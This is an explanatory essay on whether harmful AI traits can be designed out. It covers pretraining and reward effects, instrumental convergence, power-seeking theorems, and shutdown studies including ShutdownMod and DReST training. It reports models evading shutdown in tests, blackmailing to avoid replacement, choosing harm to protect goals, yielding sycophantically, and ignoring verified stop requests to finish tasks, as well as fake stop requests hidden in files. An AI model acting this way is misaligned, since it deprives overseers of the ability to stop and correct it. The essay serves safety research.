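# Can a harmful trait be designed out of an AI once its origin is understood?

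## Explaining a trait and designing it out

Biologists and psychologists can explain much of why people dominate, envy, deceive and flatter one another. Because engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from scratch, some researchers hope that explaining a harmful human trait will help to keep it out of machines. A trait here means a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, whether or not the system feels anything. Some people argue that an AI without the cause of a human trait will also lack the trait. On this view, AI should have no drive to dominate, for example, because it never evolved. Others argue, more modestly, that designers who understand the cause can take care to leave it out.

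*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is mostly about dictators, but it includes a short passage on AI. It defines malevolence as high levels of four traits that psychologists study together: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in inflicting suffering). Althaus and Baumann argue that because psychopathy and sadism evolved in some humans, these traits were probably advantageous in at least some circumstances, and that artificial agents might come to behave similarly if such behaviour proved useful during their training.

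Althaus and Baumann drew two recommendations from this. If capable AI emerges from training in which many agents interact, its builders should make sure the environment rewards cooperation and trustworthiness and gives malevolence no chance to evolve. If builders model an AI on the human brain, they should first understand what malevolence consists of there, so that they don't copy it. The passage is only a few paragraphs long and reports no experiment. Althaus and Baumann treat the training process as a possible new source of the same behaviour, which is more careful than claiming that a machine without our ancestry must be harmless.

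### Why a trait evolved and what produces it now

The two recommendations rest on different kinds of explanation, one of why sadism was once advantageous and the other of what in the brain produces it. Biologists have separated these questions since 1961, when the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished ultimate from proximate causes. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) retells Mayr's example of bird migration. The ultimate cause is that, in the past, birds that migrated left more descendants than birds that stayed put. The proximate cause is whatever triggers the behaviour in a living bird, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in its brain. Both explanations can be true at once, and Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from people treating them as rivals.

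Neither answer applies to a machine without further work, because a chatbot has no hormones and no ancestors that gained from cruelty. Its designer needs an account of how its behaviour is affected by the text it learned from, the scores used to train it and the situations people put it in. Quanta Magazine (2019) described how the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed a field called "machine behavior" to study such causes, inspired by four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates the four for AI: what engineering methods gave the machine the behaviour, what internal mechanism produces it, what incentives shaped the kinds of model that people now use, and what purpose the behaviour serves. A designer can act on the answers to the first two fairly directly.

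Laland and colleagues also object to Mayr's division, because the source of selection can evolve along with the trait it selects for. Migrating birds don't affect day length, but a peacock's tail evolves because peahens prefer it, and their preference evolves with the tail. Training in which agents compete is probably more like the peacock's case, because each agent's environment consists largely of other agents that are also changing. A designer would therefore have to check throughout training, not only at the start, that cooperation is advantageous.

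### How a language model acquires a trait

Most current evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard steps. Developers first train the model on good answers written by people. Next, people choose the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. Finally, developers apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, and use the reward model to provide the score.

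A reward model usually gives each answer a number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability. For answers A and B,

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices that people made. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point while training it to score higher. This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones, so if people tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, agreement will raise the score.

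A trait can enter an AI system by three routes. A **copied** trait comes from imitating text or demonstrations that show it. A **rewarded** trait grows because training scores it highly, whether or not anyone intended this. A **derived** trait appears because it helps with another goal the system is pursuing.

One would expect a machine that learns from human writing to copy it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default for this reason. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such copying in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining several mid-sized models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. A model trained on the ordinary mix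 of text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories and articles about badly behaved AI, amounting to about 1% of the training text, raised it from 45% to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is not far from guessing, and some of the remaining 31% may be guessing too. The differences between the models are therefore better evidence than the levels. They show that text about AI matters, and that removing most of it left a good deal of the behaviour in place.

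Reward can work against traits that a developer has deliberately trained into a model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines models that were trained for good character and then given reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour. By step 120 of the reinforcement learning, before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their written reasoning that the rule against such answers did not apply. The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model used for comparison. Before most of their seriously harmful answers, the character-trained models also called the request harmful or asked whether they should answer it. So the character training still affected their reasoning, but in these cases it did not prevent the harmful answers.

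The derived route needs neither a bad example nor a reward for harm. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests in which models "consistently chose harm over failure" when the testers had closed off every harmless way to reach a goal, but preferred an ethical way when one was open. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had a model compare pairs of goals (which would be worse to lose?) and pairs of harms (which is more severe?), and used the answers to place each goal and each harm on a scale. They then made the model choose between doing a particular harm and losing a particular goal. The sum of the two scales explained more than half of the variation in choices held back from the fit. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. That looks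 like a trade-off rather than malice, although Jaipersaud and Creager studied only one fairly old model.

The routes can also combine, and the mix can differ between models. For example, researchers usually blame post-training for a model's habit of giving way when a user disagrees without offering new evidence, reasoning that people reward agreement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this habit at 741 points along 30 training histories, each leading to a released model, from 10 model families. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation, had the user disagree, and counted how much more often the model dropped the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, when examples of instructions and answers entered the data. In Apertus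 v1 8B, it stayed low until post-training on demonstrations, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. In most of the 30 histories, the habit was present before post-training, so repairing only the reward would have been too late to prevent it. Post-training then strengthened the habit in some models and weakened it in others.

### Why a missing cause does not mean a missing trait

The fact that AI lacks the cause of a trait in humans does not prove that it lacks the trait, because the trait may have other causes. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some people who never smoked get it too. Ruling out the trait would require showing that nothing else can produce it, and research on humans cannot show this because it covers only the causes that operate in humans. An analysis of spite may be right about why natural selection favoured it in animals and still leave open whether some training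 process favours it in software.

An invented example shows how much the missing premise matters. Suppose three independent causes could each give a system some trait, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The system escapes the trait only if all three fail, so the probability that it has the trait is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.685.

If a designer finds the largest cause and removes it completely, the probability falls to 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37, which is an improvement but still far from zero. Although the removed cause had a probability of 0.5, the fall is smaller than that because another cause still produces the trait in many of the cases where the removed one would have.

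The same overlap can mislead an experimenter. Removing only the smallest cause takes the probability from 0.685 to 0.65, a change that a modest experiment could easily miss. Yet if the designer has already removed the two larger causes, the smallest one accounts for all of the risk that is left. A cause that seems to make no difference today may be the one that matters after the next repair. (Real causes are seldom independent. If all three came from the same body of text, one filter might remove them together, and if one grew stronger whenever another weakened, removing the largest would help even less.)

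If an AI lacks one cause of a harmful trait, that is a reason to expect less of the trait. How much less depends on what else could produce it.

### What optimisation does to a rare trait

The example so far treats the probabilities as fixed, but training changes them. Optimisation pressure is repeated selection or adjustment towards a higher score, and it favours whatever raises the score, including things nobody intended.

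Suppose, in a second invented example, that 1% of a system's outputs show a harmful trait and that these outputs always score higher than the rest. A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the best one. The chance that none of the 100 has the trait is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance that the winner has it is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

A trait that appeared in 1% of outputs now appears in about 63% of the winning outputs. If the developer then trains the system to imitate those winners, the next round starts from roughly 63%.

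Making the trait rarer beforehand helps less than it seems to, because selecting from ten times as many outputs cancels a tenfold cut. If careful filtering cuts the starting rate from 1% to 0.1%, the best of 100 outputs has the trait about 10% of the time instead of 63%, but the best of 1,000 has it about 63% of the time again. These figures assume that outputs with the trait always score higher than those without it. If the trait didn't affect the score, the best output would have it at the starting rate however many outputs the developer sampled, and if the trait always lowered the score, the best output would almost never have it.

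Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. If the penalty has weight β, and all outputs score the same except for an extra Δ for those with the trait, the best attainable tradeoff between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the trait by e^(Δ/β). When Δ is five times β, the multiplier is about 148, and starting odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. A trait with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models assign some probability, however tiny, to every possible text.

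Althaus and Baumann made a similar point in a footnote about brain emulations, hypothetical computer copies of human brains. Screening could keep malevolent people out of the first generation of copies, they wrote, but competitive pressure might later change the population, so there is no guarantee that malevolence would stay absent. The arithmetic supports both their worry and their advice to look at what the training environment rewards. That advice is hard to follow because few developers knowingly reward a harmful trait. They reward something else, such as winning or satisfying the user, and unintentionally reward the trait along with it.

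### When an explanation is of use to a designer

Only some explanations identify something a designer can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of theories that treat causes as "handles" for manipulating their effects. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) gives a version that does not depend on human action. In this version, X explains Y only if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must change X, affect Y only through X, and be unconnected with Y's other causes. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because air pressure affects both, but the reading does not explain the storm, since turning the needle would not bring the storm on.

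Woodward added that the relation must be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold as one changes things, though not necessarily under every change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it. This rule is a good causal explanation over a certain range, but it no longer applies once the spring is stretched so far that it breaks.

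By this standard, the claim that sadism evolved because it was advantageous may well be true but is of no direct use to an AI designer, since it concerns a history that nobody can alter and that the machine does not share. A more useful claim would be that sadism will grow in a particular system if the training score favours it, because the designer controls the score and can test the claim by training the system under two different scores. The advice to study the neural basis of malevolence would help people building a machine that copied the relevant parts of the brain, but would be of very little use to people building a present-day chatbot.

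The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. When they removed documents about AI, they replaced them with more of the remaining text, so the amount of training stayed the same. Adding text about misbehaving AI made the models worse on questions about the situations that text described, but made no difference on a separate set of questions (40% with or without it). After post-training, the model trained on the extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on the ordinary mix. More text about bad AI therefore produced worse AI only on some questions and only before post-training, and a designer who assumed the same effect in a finished product would have predicted the opposite of what happened. The benefit of adding good examples lasted much better. In one comparison after identical post-training, the model trained with added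 good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mix.

### Designing out and suppression

Designing a trait out means building or training a system so that the trait does not arise, while suppressing it means training or instructing the system not to show the trait even though its cause remains. Suppression can be useful, since a system that reliably refrains from blackmail is better than one that blackmails. But it tends to work only in situations the training covered, and a test drawn from those situations can't distinguish a suppressed trait from one that has been designed out.

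Researchers at Anthropic encountered this difference when they tried to stop Claude models from choosing blackmail in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three hypotheses about the cause. Training in good conduct might have encouraged the behaviour by accident. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training, almost all of it ordinary chat, might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. The researchers came to favour the third hypothesis, partly because misconduct fell as reinforcement learning continued, which would be hard to explain if the reward were causing it.

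The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios much like the tests. This reduced the measured misconduct but did not improve the models' results on separate, automated audits of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever blackmailed in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In terms of Woodward's barometer example, the developers had moved the needle, which doesn't change the weather. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

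To claim that it has suppressed a trait, a developer needs only to show that the behaviour has become rare in the situations that training targeted. To claim that it has designed the trait out, the developer should also be able to name the cause and show that changing the cause changes the trait. The trait should remain absent in situations unlike those in training, including ones where it would be advantageous.

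Even a low rate of harmful action in new situations can be misleading, because the agent may rarely get far enough to choose. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into how often the model reaches the point of either doing the harm or refusing it, and how often it then chooses harm. An agent that reaches that point in 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those has a harmful-action rate of only 5%. In their simulated office tasks, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. A more capable agent would presumably reach one more often. Average rates can also hide differences between models. Huang and Cai found that models with similar average rates of giving way to users did so on different questions, depending on their post-training.

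Finally, the trait should not return when developers later optimise the system for something else. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained models on documents about the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which resembled the tests. Misconduct fell, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. A harder test would be a run in which misconduct raised the score.

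## The drive to dominate

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the habits of primates onto machines. Their article, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, rests on three premises:

1. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to win social dominance, and dominance helped them to reproduce. That history is why people tend to link intelligence with a drive to dominate.
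2. Intelligence is only the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun concluded that AI will not want to dominate anyone. They wrote that intelligence does not produce the drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They pointed to female Asian elephants, which are clever and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are clever too, and live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun inferred that the drive correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

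The animal examples are decent evidence for the second premise. But the conclusion also requires that a drive to dominate can only come from evolution, and evidence about elephants can't show whether that is true.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same case by joking that we already know of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats the line with approval in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, but adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let others rewrite their goals. The footnote matters more than the joke to anyone worried about switching off a machine, because an AI with no urge to conquer could still resist shutdown.

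LeCun's position has shifted a little. In a 2016 post, quoted at length in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun wrote that a takeover would need an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". In a later Twitter post, he said that people will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". The 2019 article predicts that the trait won't arise unless someone puts it there, whereas in the Twitter post LeCun promises that engineers will keep it out, which requires a method.

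Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, renews the argument with a fuller theory of where drives come from. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself out of food and energy, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given animals many internal checks that protect them before they reach that point, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Competition for the same resources then favoured animals that grabbed more than their rivals, and Heylighen uses this to explain pecking orders, coups and wars. A language model has no such history. It stops if the electricity fails, but data centre staff maintain the supply. Developers and users select models for usefulness, so Heylighen expects AI to be submissive, even fawning.

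Heylighen rejects the premise, shared by Zador, LeCun and Boudry, that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. A language model, Heylighen argues, learns human values along with human knowledge, because both are in the text, so it can't be both brilliant and monstrous. On this view, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose making paperclips from human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen puts the probability at zero, which is too strong for any language model, especially after reinforcement learning. Heylighen partly concedes this, warning that forcing a model to maximise a single number could lead it to exploit loopholes, but reinforcement learning already does a mild version of that by training the model on a score.

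### Dominance as a means to something else

Everything so far concerns wanting dominance for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 worried instead that an AI could seek dominance as a means to other goals. Bostrom's thesis, now called instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate goals improve the chances of reaching almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The intermediate goals usually proposed are staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals. Muehlhauser replied to LeCun in 2016 that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolent AI, only about intermediate goals that happen to harm people.

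The computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." For example, a robot's only goal might be to deliver a coffee, which is worth 1 point. There is a 0.2 chance that somebody will switch the robot off first. The robot can disable the switch before setting out, but this would subtract 0.05 from its score.

- Leaving the switch alone yields 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- Disabling it yields 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

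A robot that maximises expected value disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no interest in ruling anybody. In general, if p is the chance of interruption, V is the value of the goal and c is the value lost by disabling the switch, the robot disables it whenever pV is greater than c. Here, any chance of interruption above 5% is enough.

LeCun and Russell argued about this example in September 2019 under LeCun's Facebook post of the *Terminator* article, and Zador and several other researchers joined in. LeCun first replied that the robot's self-preservation ends once the coffee arrives. That is correct, because V is then zero. But a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee never reaches that point.

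LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective, like building a car without brakes. In the example, if the designer subtracts a fixed penalty for disabling the switch, any penalty above 0.15 makes the robot leave it alone. But if a delivery is worth 10 instead of 1, leaving the switch alone yields 8 and disabling it yields 9.95, so the penalty has to exceed 1.95. A fixed penalty therefore has to be large enough for the highest stakes the robot will face.

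Boudry suggests a better rule, under which any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. If the scoring system detects the resistance, disabling the switch earns nothing, whatever the stakes, so the incentive is gone. Catching one attempt in six is enough to make disabling the switch yield slightly less than leaving it alone, but if the chance of interruption is one half, the system has to catch nearly half of the attempts. LeCun and Boudry are right that a safeguard is easy to write down, but it is hard to recognise resistance in all its forms, such as a robot that leaves the switch intact and takes a route where nobody can reach it.

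Zador objected that killing or disabling people might be a solution to the robot's problem without being a natural one, much as X = 642 and Y = −638 is a solution to X + Y = 4. It would also be risky, because people would retaliate. That is a good reason to avoid violence (c would be large), but a much weaker reason to avoid quietly disabling a switch. LeCun added that intermediate goals must be weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. Orangutans do show that a capable mind need not seek power, but the minds that companies build may not resemble them in this respect.

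Russell then brought up Facebook itself, which LeCun had said used to maximise clicks and had stopped. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it proved that they notice and fix the mistake. By the end LeCun was listing points they probably agreed on: nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. They still disagreed about whether anyone would accidentally build a powerful system whose objective couldn't be changed. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the quarrel was partly about acceptable risk, and that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell might not.

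LeCun's remedy has a gap. Changing a robot's objective interferes with its current goal just as switching it off does, so a robot with a reason to resist being switched off seems to have a reason to resist the change too. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure by that goal's standards, because the agent no longer has the goal. If they are right, LeCun's remedy is safer than it looks. The robot would still have a reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from getting the coffee without changing its goal.

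Boudry has a more general objection to instrumental convergence. A chess program "wants" to win, but no chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to give checkmate. Goals in software can be conditional and limited in time, and Boudry thinks they always should be. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that instrumental convergence "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled", and treats natural selection among self-copying AIs as the better-understood danger. However, the chess program is weak evidence because none of its possible moves affects its power supply, while an agent that can run commands on its host computer has moves that do.

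### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot is one agent with one goal, but in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something about agents in general. Thorstad (2026) explains their result in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and then criticizes how people use it.

If an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being shut down, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of these assignments. In the other three quarters of cases, the best choice is to stay on, because the agent stays on in three of the four states. With 99 other states instead of three, shutdown would be best in 1% of cases.

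Turner and colleagues generalised this to any environment with a finite number of states, in which an agent collects a reward in each state it visits and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the value of the best possible course of action from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later, whatever "well" turns out to mean. They then proved two things. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most reshufflings of the rewards. And if two actions lead to separate regions of this kind, the action that keeps more options open is the best one at least as often.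 Since shutdown is usually a state with no way out, the best policy tends to avoid it.

The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally. They also count reward functions regardless of which ones training would produce. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address the second problem in 2023 by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, most of those functions can favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they were never taught about albino snakes. Training carries over to new cases, though imperfectly, so the reward functions that fit it are not all equally likely.

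Thorstad objects to counting states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland holds the most options, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go there, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

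The other objections are that an AI that avoids shutdown wouldn't necessarily try to dominate people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, accepts that highly capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but notes that disempowering humans could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

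To see whether AI has anything like the scruples that keep him from robbing a bank, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused, citing the harm. This is some evidence of scruples, but good answers in a chat are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. When Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause of Claude's misconduct, they came to suspect that its good behaviour in chat did not carry over to other settings.

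These objections seriously weaken the theorems as forecasts of catastrophe. They don't affect the coffee robot example, because the robot's goal is given and the argument doesn't depend on counting possible rewards. A designer who knows what behavior a system's training rewards should work out the incentive directly, as in that example, and has little need for a theorem about most possible rewards.

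### Shutdown in tests of current models

Researchers have run many tests of whether models let people stop them. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others cut its rate to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later found that adding an explanation of exactly how to comply to the strengthened instruction eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

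Boudry answered results of this kind in a comment on the Human Progress newsletter. The same models resist in one setup and comply in another, depending on the wording, which to Boudry looks like role-play and not like a stable drive to stay alive. That is good evidence against a built-in survival instinct. It is weaker evidence against a derived trait, which should come and go with the circumstances, because an agent has reason to avoid shutdown only when shutdown gets in the way of its goal. (Some models have also blackmailed people in tests to avoid replacement, and the same dispute surrounds those results.)

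A more recent study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested models in a setting closer to ordinary work. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents and developers working on software, then recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it.

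The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set. Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In roughly a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model explained that the task came first. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

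Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, the pattern looks much more like the coffee robot protecting its task than like an agent seeking power. Boudry's claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption is not quite right for agents in the middle of a task.

Developers also can't fix this just by making agents quicker to obey. In a version of the test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. Qwen stopped for none, but it ignored almost half of the genuine requests on the second set of coding tasks.

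### Thornley's agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also worked on ShutdownMod, has spent several years trying to turn the explanation into a design. Thornley starts from a theorem, published in 2024, about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or stop others from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably stop others from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it itself. Both behaviors are a problem, so a designer would want an agent with no preference either way.

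Theorems of this kind share the condition that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposes to give that up. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the target as "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment the agent shuts down. The condition has two parts:

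- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
- It does have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

"Preference" here refers only to choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it picks X every time, and it lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Lacking a preference is different from valuing the two equally. An agent that valued a short run scoring 3 exactly as much as a long run scoring 6 would switch to the long run if its score rose to 7. A POST agent would still pick at random, because the lengths still differ.

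In the real world, an agent can rarely choose its length and can only change the odds. Thornley shows that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up just to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, suppose two options leave the same lengths possible. If one option is at least as good as the other at every length, and better at one of them, the agent takes it, whatever the probabilities.

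Suppose, for example, that the coffee robot can cut its chance of being interrupted from 20% to 1% by disabling its off switch (somebody might still pull out the battery).

| | If somebody stops it early | If it keeps running | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Disable the switch | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

An ordinary robot looks at the last column and disables the switch. A Neutral robot compares the options separately for each length. Leaving the switch alone is better by 0.05 in each of the first two columns, so it does that. It behaves as if it could not affect when it will stop.

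The 1% keeps interruption possible even after the switch is disabled. In the original example, disabling the switch made interruption impossible, so the two options no longer left the same lengths open, and the rule gives no answer. That may not matter much in practice, since few actions make anything certain. A more awkward case arises when removing the switch helps the robot, for example because the switch blocks the shortest route and removing it saves time worth 0.05. Disabling the switch then scores higher in both columns, so a Neutral robot does it. Neutrality removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it doesn't make the agent protect the switch.

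To train such an agent, Cullen and colleagues use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same environment many times and can't remember which lengths it chose before. On run number i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m),

where c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1 (0.9 in the experiments). Dividing by m means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run count the same. The first factor penalises repetition. With two lengths, repeating the first run's choice on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that chose the same length 32 times in a row would earn only a fifth of the usual reward on the last run. As the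 agent has no memory, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random and then do as well as possible for the length it has chosen. An earlier paper by Thornley's group proves that every policy that maximises this reward does exactly that.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) tested the DReST reward on very simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues moved on to neural networks, with 976 grids for training and 200 unseen ones for testing. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0 (always choosing the same run length) to 1 (choosing two lengths equally often), and usefulness as the share of available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. In the latest figures, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.00 on neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 on usefulness,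 while DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. The DReST agents' higher usefulness is surprising. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids and worse on new ones, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising.

The language-model results needed a second attempt. In April 2026 the researchers reported a neutrality of 0.96 for one model, but they later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results. A revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* in October shuffled the options and used four models. Each prompt described a task, such as analysing data for an economist, and let the model choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. The neutrality scores on unseen kinds of task were:

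| Model | Before training | After ordinary reward | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher. For scale, a steady 5-to-1 split between two lengths would score 0.65, and a 7-to-3 split would score 0.88.

The more interesting test resembled the coffee example and was unlike anything in the training. In one prompt, a model summarising a legal case could spend time on a script that made a later shutdown more likely. Doing so lowered its score by 2 points no matter when shutdown came, but raised its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A Neutral agent does not make this trade. DReST models sacrificed points to influence shutdown less often than models trained on an ordinary reward, by 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the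 model, and by 17 to 27 percentage points when there was little to gain.

So the effect carries over to a new kind of choice, but only partly. The models are also small, and they answer multiple-choice questions about a shutdown that never happens. Their situation is quite different from that of an agent with a live task and access to its own controls.

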